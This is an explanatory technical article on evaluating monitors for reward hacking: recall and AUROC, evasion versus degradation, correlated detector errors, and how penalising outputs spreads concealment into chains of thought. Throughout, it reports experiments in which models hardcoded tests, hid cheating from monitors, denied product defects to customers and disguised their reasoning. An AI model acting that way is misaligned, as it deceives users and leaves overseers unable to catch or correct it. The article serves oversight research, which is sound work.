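Recall at a false positive rate f is Φ(d′ − z), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The threshold z is measured in standard deviations above the honest mean and set so that a share f of honest attempts exceeds it. For f = 2%, z is 2.05, and for f = 1%, it is 2.33.

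| d′ | AUROC | Recall at 2% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 48% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 83% | 75% |

An AUROC of 0.92 sounds good, but the detector would miss more than half of all hacks at 2% false positives.

A probe's actual recall can be lower than the formula predicts. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by tool-using agents. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, recall would be about 79% at a 2% false positive rate and 71% at 1%. The actual figures were 56.8% and 18.9%. The comparison is rough, because the study set its false positive rate on single turns but counted detections over whole trajectories. Still, the highest-scoring 1% of neutral turns scored above about four fifths of the trajectories with falsification.

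Training against a detector could also break the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If the model learned to disguise half its hacks perfectly and left the other half obvious, the hacks' scores would form two separate groups. The developer could easily catch the obvious half, but would have to flag about 80% of honest work to catch 90% of all hacks. The developer could not see this from an average such as d′.

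Accuracy, the share of all attempts that the monitor classifies correctly, is a poor measure when bad behaviour is rare. Before the customer-support model learned to conceal defects, it denied them in only 0.7% of the relevant cases. At that stage, Bakker and Anwar's monitor was 97.8% accurate, but its recall was zero.

### Evasion and degradation

Lowering the threshold may repair a detector that catches fewer hacks after training. This works if training has produced only evasion, where hacks score lower than before and fall below the old threshold, but not if it has produced degradation, where the detector is worse at telling hacks from honest work at any threshold.

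In the following example, honest attempts start with an average score of 0 and hacks with an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.05 before training and does not change it.

| Change during training | Honest average | Hack average | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 83% | 2% | 3 |
| All scores fall by 2 | −2 | 1 | 15% | below 0.01% | 3 |
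| Only hacks fall by 2 | 0 | 1 | 15% | 2% | 1 |
| Only honest attempts rise by 2 | 2 | 3 | 83% | 48% | 1 |

If all scores fall by 2, perhaps because the model now writes tidier code overall, recall drops to 15%, but the detector still separates hacks from honest work as well as before. Lowering the threshold by 2 restores both original rates. If only the hacks' scores fall, recall drops to the same 15%, and the developer can get back to 83% only by flagging 48% of honest work. This case combines evasion and degradation. The last row shows degradation without evasion, where honest code now looks suspicious and the hacks are no better hidden.

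A developer cannot distinguish the two middle cases using recall at the old threshold, so they should also report the false positive rate and AUROC or d′ on the trained model's own outputs. Resetting the threshold also requires labels, because the developer has to know which of the new outputs are honest.

### Measures that test the reasoning

OpenAI researchers proposed a wider set of measures for chains of thought in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025). *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of their evaluations, in which a monitor reads the reasoning and some context but not the final answer. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts a property of the final response. Process evaluations check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task. Intervention evaluations run the same question with and without an added influence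 to establish its effect on behaviour. They then test whether the monitor can detect that influence in the reasoning.

The score for outcome properties is the g-mean, the square root of recall × (1 − false positive rate). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same product without the square root. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the product falls from 0.93 to 0.10. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0, however rare the bad behaviour is, so the product avoids the main weakness of accuracy. But it weights both kinds of error equally. A monitor that catches half the hacks with no false alarms scores 0.5, the same as one that catches every hack but flags half of all honest work.

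Intervention evaluations can provide a kind of ground truth where no hidden test exists, because researchers know what they added to the prompt. But *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that whether the addition caused a particular answer is a counterfactual question. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 runs with one. The hint may have caused as few as 40 of those 70 answers or as many as all of them, so the paper puts bounds on the monitor's recall for answers caused by the hint instead of giving a single value. Its definition also leaves out cases in which the hint changed the model's reasoning but not the outcome.

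### Comparing with a run without the penalty

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published an early demonstration of concealment under training, an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger coding model for cheating. Under too much pressure from the penalty, the coding model learned to hide its cheating but still cheated at a significant rate. A developer who had only GPT-4o's verdicts would have thought the penalty had worked.

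Such an experiment needs a control run with the same starting model, tasks and number of steps but no penalty, because ordinary training can also make a detector worse. If recall starts at 90% and falls to 60% in the control run and to 20% in the penalised run, the penalty accounts for 40 of the 70 points lost.

Anwar and colleagues made this comparison in all three of their environments, using three random seeds for each run. They used 7-billion-parameter models and a monitor of the same size that received the prompt and the chain of thought. In the mathematics and Lean environments, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the model trained on the task reward alone. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Adding the monitor's penalty lowered accuracy further in all three environments,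 but it also slowed the growth of hacking in the mathematics and Lean environments.

In the coding environment, the penalised model hacked less for about the first 400 steps. It then learned to disguise its reasoning and went back to hacking. A developer who stopped checking against the hidden test at step 400 would have recorded the penalty as a success.

These curves show accuracy, which depends on how often the model hacks as well as how well it conceals the hacking. A monitor with 10% recall and a 2% false positive rate is 80% accurate when a fifth of attempts are hacks and 28% accurate when four fifths are. The researchers found disguised reasoning in the outputs, which suggests that the concealment was real, but recall would have better measured how much there was.

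Anwar and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate how completely the chains of thought accounted for the final answers, on a scale from 0 to 4. With the penalty, the rating rose from 0.81 to 1.67 in the coding environment and from 2.13 to 3.27 in mathematics. The judge therefore considered the reasoning more complete in the same runs where the monitor had become less accurate, so a rating of how good the reasoning looks can't replace a label of what the model did.

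Mutual information may be a more useful warning sign when labels are missing. It measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. During penalised training, it fell together with the monitor's accuracy. The average correlation between the two was 0.84 in the coding environment and 0.48 in mathematics, but they were almost unrelated in the Lean environment. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought can improve on monitoring the prompt alone only if this mutual information is above zero, though a positive value does not guarantee improvement.

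### Making concealed hacking visible again

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Bakker and Anwar tried to undo the damage done by training against a monitor. They trained three models on the coding task with the monitor's penalty and chose the one that hacked most. They then trained it further without the task reward or the penalty, using only their reward for informative reasoning, measured by mutual information. This reward concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. The full method also limited how far the model could change the code it would write after a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private encoding.

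They tested the results on 192 new problems, with four attempts at each. A hack was a solution that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The last two rows below follow from their counts:

| | Concealing model | Information reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Passes all tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Recall | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
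| Attempts flagged | 1.6% | 24.6% | 12.4% |
| Missed hacks, as a share of all attempts | 85% | 5% | 17% |

With the full method, hacking fell by more than two thirds while the share of attempts flagged rose about eightfold. A developer who chose the model with the fewest flagged attempts would have picked the concealing model, which hacked in 86% of attempts.

Which of the two repaired versions is better depends on the measure. The information reward alone gives higher recall, fewer missed hacks and a higher product of recall and specificity (0.44 against 0.36), but its monitor raises five times as many false alarms on honest work. If the scores behind the monitor's verdicts were normally distributed with equal spread, d′ would be about 0.95 for the information reward alone and 1.44 for the full method. At the full method's 3.9% false positive rate, the monitor would then catch only about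 21% of hacks with the information reward alone, compared with 37% with the full method. The version trained with the information reward alone also hacked less partly because it got worse at programming, and 69% of its attempts failed even the visible tests. The full method looks better overall, but the figures are averages over three and five training runs that varied considerably, and all the runs started from the same concealing model.

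Most of the improvement came from new reasoning that led to honest solutions, so the rise in recall does not mean that the model now admits to the hacks it used to hide. To test this, Bakker and Anwar gave the original concealing model reasoning from the models repaired with the full method and had it write the code that followed. The code passed all the tests 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when the model used its own reasoning. The 37.4% recall applies to the hacks that remained, which may differ from those that disappeared.

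The customer-support model showed a similar change. After the full method, its denials of defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor's recall on those denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected lies therefore fell from about 34% to about 2% of all relevant cases.

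## When two detectors make the same mistakes

Two detectors may be called independent if they currently miss different cases, so that each catches much of what the other misses. They may also be called independent if one keeps working after a model is trained against the other. A pair can have either property without the other. A developer can measure how much the detectors' misses overlap before training starts, but only training experiments can show whether the other detector keeps working.

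The case for using several detectors usually assumes that their misses are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which, under this assumption, a 1% chance of failure falls to one in ten billion when several safeguards would all have to fail. MacDermott's calculation that passing seven detectors raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56% makes the same assumption. If all seven made identical mistakes, passing them all would be no more evidence of alignment than passing one, and the chance would be 2%.

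Software engineers once made a similar assumption, that backup programs would fail independently. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by twelve language models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

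### Selecting on one detector and checking with another

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how shared mistakes affect a held-out detector. Let V be the amount of true misconduct in an output, with variance σ² across everything the model writes. Each detector's score is V plus an error:

D₁ = V + e₁

D₂ = V + e₂

The two detectors' errors average zero, have variance τ² and are unrelated to V, but they have correlation ρ with each other. For example, tidy comments might lower both detectors' suspicion scores for the same hardcoded function.

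Suppose the developer keeps only outputs with low D₁, so that the average D₁ falls by Δ. Some of these outputs score low because they contain less misconduct, and others because e₁ happens to be low. If all the variables are normally distributed, the average of any other quantity falls by Δ times its covariance with D₁, divided by the variance of D₁. That gives

fall in V = Δ·σ² / (σ² + τ²)

fall in D₂ = Δ·(σ² + ρτ²) / (σ² + τ²)

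With σ² = τ² = 1 and Δ = 2, misconduct falls by 1, half as much as D₁ suggests. If ρ is 0, D₂ also falls by 1, so the held-out detector shows the true improvement. If ρ is 0.8, D₂ falls by 1.8 and seems to confirm almost everything D₁ showed. The overstatement is worse when both detectors are noisier:

| ρ | Fall in D₂ when τ² = 1 (V falls by 1) | Fall in D₂ when τ² = 4 (V falls by 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
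| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.68 |

A held-out detector can be useful even if it is much weaker than the one used for selection. Suppose D₁ has an error variance of 1, D₂ has an error variance of 4, and their errors are uncorrelated. A single D₂ score is a poor measure of misconduct in one output, but the average D₂ score still falls by 1, with a standard error of only about 0.07 over 1,000 outputs. A weak detector whose errors are uncorrelated with D₁'s can therefore measure an average change better than a strong detector that shares D₁'s errors, as long as the weak detector's score still rises one for one with misconduct.

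Reinforcement learning can make this model inaccurate, because the developer measures σ², τ² and ρ on outputs from before training. Suppose one hack in 10,000 uses a disguise that fools both detectors. The disguise would barely affect ρ, and a sample of a few hundred hacks would probably not contain it. But if training made the disguise common, D₂ would miss most hacks, however low ρ had been at the start.

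Afrin and Shihab (2026) run into the same difficulty in their theoretical analysis, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They consider a generator that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the best score. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the score overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v·log K) on average, leaving aside any error that affects all the candidates equally. With v = 1, this limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. The limit still holds if the generator adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors meet the same condition on their tails given what the generator has already seen. Afrin and Shihab say this condition can fail when a policy changes together with its training, so their guarantee doesn't cover that case.

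### The floor on averaging

A developer might hope to remove errors by averaging many detectors. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kτ² + k(k − 1)ρτ²] / k² = τ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as the developer adds detectors, but the first stays, so the variance never falls below ρτ². With τ² = 1:

| Number of detectors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.56 |
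|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The average of k detectors whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent detectors. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 when ρ is 0.2 and about 1.8 when ρ is 0.56.

Selecting on the average of several detectors makes more of the improvement real. With σ² = τ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the share of the fall in the score that reflects less misconduct rises from 50% with one detector to 78% with ten, and approaches 83% as more are added. Near that limit, however, almost all the remaining error is shared. A held-out detector with the same correlation to the others would fall by about the same amount as the average, so the developer could not tell from it that about 17% of the fall came from shared error.

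Agreement among the detectors doesn't mean they are right, either. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement measures only the errors that averaging tends to cancel, so detectors can agree closely while all being wrong in the same direction.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

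Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't apply directly to detectors. Two monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts always agree when both are wrong, because each case has only one wrong verdict. A developer instead needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that can do this, called error consistency:

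κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their errors. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

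One study found that, across 130 models, more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A detector may therefore share mistakes with the model it checks as well as with other detectors. These results come from multiple-choice questions and do not establish what causes the similarity.

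Two studies of judge panels are more relevant to combining detectors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but were wrong on 9% of those 319. Kohli estimated that if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

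Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. They built ten judges from five small open-weight models, with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on the RewardBench dataset, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56 there and 0.60 on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. At a correlation of 0.56, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of cases are both wrong on 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

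The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three most accurate frontier judges alone scored 93.3%. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) likewise found that the average correlation between monitors barely predicts how much a developer gains by combining them. A weak judge's errors can have a low correlation with a strong judge's because the weak judge makes so many more. Such a judge may be acceptable for estimating an average over many outputs, as in the example with D₂, but it is a poor basis for a verdict on a single output.

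### Combining detectors that ask different questions

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares adding more detectors of the same kind with adding different ones. Its benchmark, MOOD, has a deliberately narrow training set and seven test sets of failures absent from the training set, including jailbreaks, scheming and lies about failed function calls. The researchers trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on the narrow set.

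They then added two out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unlike the training data a conversation is. One uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard model's activations lie from its usual activations on safe conversations, taking account of how much those normally vary. Recall at a 1% false positive rate was as follows:

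| Detectors | Average over seven test sets | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Lies about missing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 38.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 0.6% |
| Five guard models | 37.1% | 48.4% | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| One guard model with both out-of-distribution detectors | 45.7% | 70.0% | 51.4% | 0.7% |

Five guard models did slightly worse than one because, as Feng and colleagues found, their outputs were all highly correlated. The out-of-distribution detectors helped because they tested whether the conversation was unfamiliar, which depends less on how the guard model defines safety.

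The last column shows a blind spot they all share. Function calls in the training data always succeeded and had the label "safe", so the guard models learned to treat function calls as safe even when the assistant lied about an error. Every method that Feng and colleagues tried caught less than 20% of the failures in each of the two function-calling test sets and in the insecure code set.

The combination also caused false alarms. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%. A developer who used such a detector during reinforcement learning would probably face the same problem repeatedly, since the model's honest behaviour can become unfamiliar too.

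### Differences that should lower the correlation

Choosing a detector from another company seems to help less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but on Helm this raised their agreement when both were wrong by only 2 percentage points. That agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

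Rewording the prompt had almost no effect in Kohli's tests, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Retraining the same model from another random seed also adds little variety. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36–0.39 between judges that differed only in their training seed.

The evidence is better for changing what the detector reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a probe, which reads the model's activations, with external classifiers, which read the conversation, in a system for blocking jailbreaks. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and an external classifier's was lower than that between two external classifiers' scores. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same distribution of data.

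Training the detectors on different data should also help, particularly when the blind spot comes from the data, as it did with MOOD's function calls. A developer could reasonably start by pairing an LLM monitor that reads the finished code with a probe trained on separately collected examples of hacking, but would still have to measure how often both miss the same hacks.

### Estimating the correlation from labelled cases

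A developer estimates ρ by running both detectors on the same labelled cases and recording where each is wrong. Hacks and honest attempts need separate estimates, because two detectors may miss the same hacks without raising the same false alarms. If the developer correlates raw scores instead of errors, mixing the two groups would make the detectors look too similar, since any two working detectors score hacks higher than honest attempts.

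Suppose the developer has 200 known hacks. Each detector misses 40, and both miss the same 20. For yes-or-no errors the correlation, usually written φ, is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hacks that each detector misses, and p₁₂ is the share that both miss. In the example, φ = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. If the detectors had been independent, about 8 hacks would have escaped both. The second detector catches 80% of all hacks but only 50% of those the first one misses. The lower figure matters most to a developer planning to train against the first detector, because training will favour the hacks that detector misses.

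With 200 hacks, the 95% confidence interval for φ runs from about 0.22 to 0.53. Kohli found that about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of judges. But that estimate averaged over 36 pairs of judges that were each wrong about a third of the time. Two accurate detectors make fewer errors, so the developer needs more cases.

Two detectors may also make the same mistakes because some cases are hard. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty, as measured by disagreement among the human annotators, therefore explained little of the overlap. By contrast, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that two probes on the same network had a failure correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 above the baseline expected from difficulty. Overlap is equally harmful whatever its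 cause, but the baseline helps a developer judge whether replacing one of the detectors would reduce it.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because every detector that judges a mislabelled case correctly will appear to be wrong. Suppose two judges each agree with the labels 92% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, their measured correlation would be about 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found among frontier judges. When they tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of all labels, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that test used the open-weight judges, whose own errors are so common that a few wrong labels make little difference.

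Their RewardBench result for frontier judges is therefore less certain than it looks, especially since language models had produced some of the labels in the version they used, which is why Kohli avoided it. Their other dataset gives firmer support. The frontier judges agreed with only 71% of its labels, so if their errors were independent, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a correlation of 0.60.

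Afrin and Shihab prove that detectors' scores alone, without labels, cannot reveal an error that all the detectors share. If every detector gives an output a score of 2, the output's true level of misconduct might be 2, or it might be 4 with every detector scoring it 2 too low.

To handle noisy labels, Afrin and Shihab suggest measuring the detectors' errors against two separate references. The developer calculates the covariance between the errors measured against one reference and those measured against the other. The noise cancels out if the references' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the detectors' errors. For code, a hidden test and a human reviewer would probably come closer to meeting this condition than two language models would. Afrin and Shihab have confirmed the method only on simulated data.

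## How training on one detector changes another

Even if two detectors rarely miss the same hacks at first, training against one can change what the other reads. OpenAI's policy of training on behaviour and holding out the chain of thought works only if this effect is small. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested for the effect in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* by penalising small models only for what they wrote in their final answers. In every setting they tried, the penalised content also became rarer in the chain of thought. They call this effect feedback spillover. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

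### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Suppose a model reads a task x, writes reasoning z and then gives an answer y. A detector that reads only the answer gives it a suspicion score P, so the attempt earns R_task − λP. Under the policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning, the attempt changes the model's weights in the direction

(R_task − λP)·∇log π(z | x) + (R_task − λP)·∇log π(y | x, z)

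Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives this answer. Each ∇log π is the change in the weights that makes that reasoning or answer more likely. P appears in both terms, even though the detector never reads z.

Its presence in the left-hand term causes what Drori and colleagues call conditional feedback spillover. A model's later text depends on its earlier text, so a model that has written in its reasoning that it will cheat is more likely to admit it in the answer. Suppose the model cheats and passes on every attempt, for a reward of 1. Frank reasoning leads to a frank answer 80% of the time, and guarded reasoning leads to one 20% of the time. Let P be 1 for a frank answer and 0 for any other, and let λ be 1. The average reward after the penalty is then 0.2 for frank reasoning and 0.8 for guarded reasoning,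 so training favours guarded reasoning, although the model cheats just as much.

The right-hand term concerns only how the model writes answers, but the model uses the same weights to write its reasoning. If it learns not to mention cheating in its answers, it may stop mentioning cheating anywhere, an effect called parametric feedback spillover.

Each kind of spillover has its own remedy, which does not fix the other kind. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the left-hand term, so the reasoning gets credit only for the task reward. In the example, frank and guarded reasoning would both earn 1, and training would favour neither. To deal with the shared weights, a developer can have one model write the reasoning and another read it and write the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed this arrangement, which Drori and colleagues call "mind & face".

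### Results in three settings

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to solve a text puzzle and submit its answer by running a Python script that checked it. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could pass reliably only by reading the answer stored in the script. They tried two penalties on the model's output. One applied whenever the output contained the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. The other applied whenever an LLM judge found that the output talked about reading the script's code.

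In the second setting, which involved no cheating, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied if its answer contained the derivative in fully expanded form. The expanded derivative stands in for any intermediate step a developer might want to see.

To measure spillover, Drori and colleagues applied the same check to the reasoning but never trained on the result. The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The reward includes the penalty, and the detection rate is the share of attempts in which the check found the content in the reasoning.

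| Setting | Reward, penalty only | Detection rate, penalty only | Reward, both remedies | Detection rate, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, word penalty | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 85% |
| Script, LLM judge | 0.45 | 6% | 0.53 | 21% |
| Polynomials | 1.0 | near 0% | 1.0 | 26% |

With the word penalty, the model read the answer from the script in nearly every attempt, and its reasoning almost never contained the word. Without any penalty, the judge detected talk of reading the code in only 17% of attempts, and the penalty cut those detections by about two thirds. Using both remedies together undid the spillover in both versions.

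The polynomial result is weaker evidence of concealment. The prompt included worked examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require the expanded derivative. Without training, Qwen-14B didn't follow these examples, but the penalty may have led it to do so. If so, the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning partly because the model no longer used it.

In the third setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer. The researchers again randomised the correct answers, so the model had to rely on the hint. An LLM judge penalised answers that mentioned the hint, and the model then mentioned it much less in its reasoning while still using it. Each remedy lowered the reward. Using both kept the reasoning about as open as it was without a penalty, but brought the reward close to zero. Drori and colleagues'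 claim that their remedies improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training holds only for the script and polynomial tasks.

They recommend that developers stop assuming a chain of thought stays monitorable when training penalises only the outputs, and that any safety case relying on the chain of thought explain how the developer limited spillover. They also say their results are consistent with earlier work in which models failed to hide reasoning they had to write down to do the task. Their models left out steps they could do without writing them down, or claimed to have used a different method. Spillover should therefore be a smaller problem for misconduct that takes a lot of planning.

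### Objections to the early results

The same group had reported the effect in July 2025. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) used a similar script task, which the group had made impossible to solve honestly. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied with several caveats: the hack needed little or no reasoning, the model could learn tricks specific to one task, and it had to cheat every time to earn any reward. The penalty was also designed to cause concealment. The judge saw the model's explanation of each command but not the command itself, so it was scoring something very close to the reasoning.

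Shah was also not alarmed by the size of the effect. The judge's average penalty on the chain of thought fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the model's pass rate fell by 11 percentage points. He suggested that rewards that encourage concealment might make models worse at their tasks, which would give developers a reason to avoid such rewards, or that the penalty might have stopped some of the cheating, as intended.

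Luke Marks accepted the caveats but answered the last one with a longer run. After 40,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 in the original runs, the judge's penalty on the reasoning had fallen to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, up from an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. Concealment may therefore reduce task performance less with more training, though this was only one run. Marks added that the group had found the effect without much searching. The word penalties worked at the first attempt, and the output penalty worked properly after the group tried a few different prompts for the judge.

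Tomek Korbak, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a penalty on a single word might make the model less likely to produce that word anywhere. Suppressing a word everywhere wouldn't work for more complicated kinds of concealment. He also expected less spillover in larger models and in models with more reasoning training, and he suggested giving a model separate vocabularies for its reasoning and its answers.

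The later experiments address the complaint about a single task, and the use of LLM judges partly addresses Korbak's point about single words. But in two of the three settings the model still had to cheat to earn the task reward, and all the models were small. The results show that spillover can happen easily, but not how large it would be in a frontier model that could also earn its reward without cheating.

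### Six detectors and one easy hack

Drori and colleagues measured spillover from answers to reasoning by applying the same check to both. In 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, ran a broader experiment testing whether training against one kind of detector also damages a different kind.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP-Honeypot, the coding environment in which the model can pass by hardcoding the answer to a visible test. They used the penalised reward R_task − λP, usually with λ = 1. Because they wanted the model to cheat, they also did some runs with λ = 0.5 and others in which λ rose steadily from 0 to 1. In runs where the model stayed honest, it solved at most about 60% of the exercises. With λ = 0.5, a hack could therefore earn more reward than honest work even at a suspicion score of nearly 0.8, and while λ was close to 0, almost any hack did.

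Four of the six detectors were LLM monitors. Claude Haiku 3 was the weak monitor, with an AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks from the environment, and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one, with an AUROC of 0.99. Each had one version that read only the output and another that also read the chain of thought. The other two detectors were linear probes. One was trained to recognise deception using other kinds of data, and the other was trained on human-written honest and hardcoded solutions to the same exercises.

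The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model in training. The researchers passed text from the model in training through this copy, asked a follow-up question about whether it had been hacking, and took the probe's score at the end. A probe could therefore get worse only if the model in training wrote different text. The researchers could not have detected a change in how that model represented deception internally if its text stayed the same.

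They also ran controls with no detector in the reward. Most detectors became slightly worse at separating hacks from honest work in these runs too, probably because the model hacked more and its outputs changed. The researchers subtracted this decline from the results of the penalised runs. The control is especially important because the environment penalises long answers, and pressure for brevity can make reasoning less informative even without a monitor. Some of the models that Bakker and Anwar set out to repair had lost information in this way.

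### What carried over

The researchers measured evasion by the fall in the average suspicion score of hacks, and degradation by the fall in d′.

Evasion carried over most clearly between the two versions of the weak monitor. When the model learned to get hacks past the version that read only the output, its hacks also looked less suspicious to the version that read the chain of thought, and vice versa. Either version would therefore have been a poor held-out check on training against the other.

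Evasion also carried over between LLM monitors and probes, but less. Training against LLM monitors made the probes rate hacks as slightly less suspicious. Training against probes had a similar effect on LLM monitors, though apparently less often, and the estimates were very uncertain.

Degradation followed a different pattern. Training against a probe considerably degraded all the LLM monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weak monitor also degraded the probes. In some cases a held-out detector degraded more than the detector used in the reward, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They found that detectors often got worse by rating honest code as more suspicious.

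Training against the strong monitor had the opposite effect, making most other detectors better at separating hacks from honest work than they were in the control. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to train against the best detector available, but the model never badly fooled the strong monitor in these runs. The model explored hacking only when the penalty was very low, and the comparison included only runs in which hacking exceeded 10% at some point. The comparison therefore gives little information about what happens when a model learns to fool a strong monitor under a heavy penalty.

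The same 10% filter applies to the other results on average evasion and degradation. It makes sense for studying concealment, since a model that never hacks has nothing to conceal. But it excludes runs in which the penalty kept the model from hacking, so the results don't measure the average effect of training against a detector.

### The slope β

Average changes say little about a detector that rarely moves. To estimate what would happen if a model did fool the strong monitor, the Aether researchers fitted a straight line relating changes in the trained-against detector to changes in each held-out detector. The slope of the line is β. If a and b are the two changes, then

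β = Cov(a, b) / Var(a)

A β of 0.11, for example, means that if training against the weak monitor lowered its average suspicion score for hacks by 0.10, from 0.90 to 0.80, a held-out probe's score would fall by only 0.011 on average, say from 0.80 to 0.789.

β was about 1 or more from either version of the strong monitor to the weak monitors. So for the few hacks that the strong monitor rated less suspicious, the weak monitors' suspicion ratings fell by about as much or more. β was much smaller from the weak monitors to other detectors.

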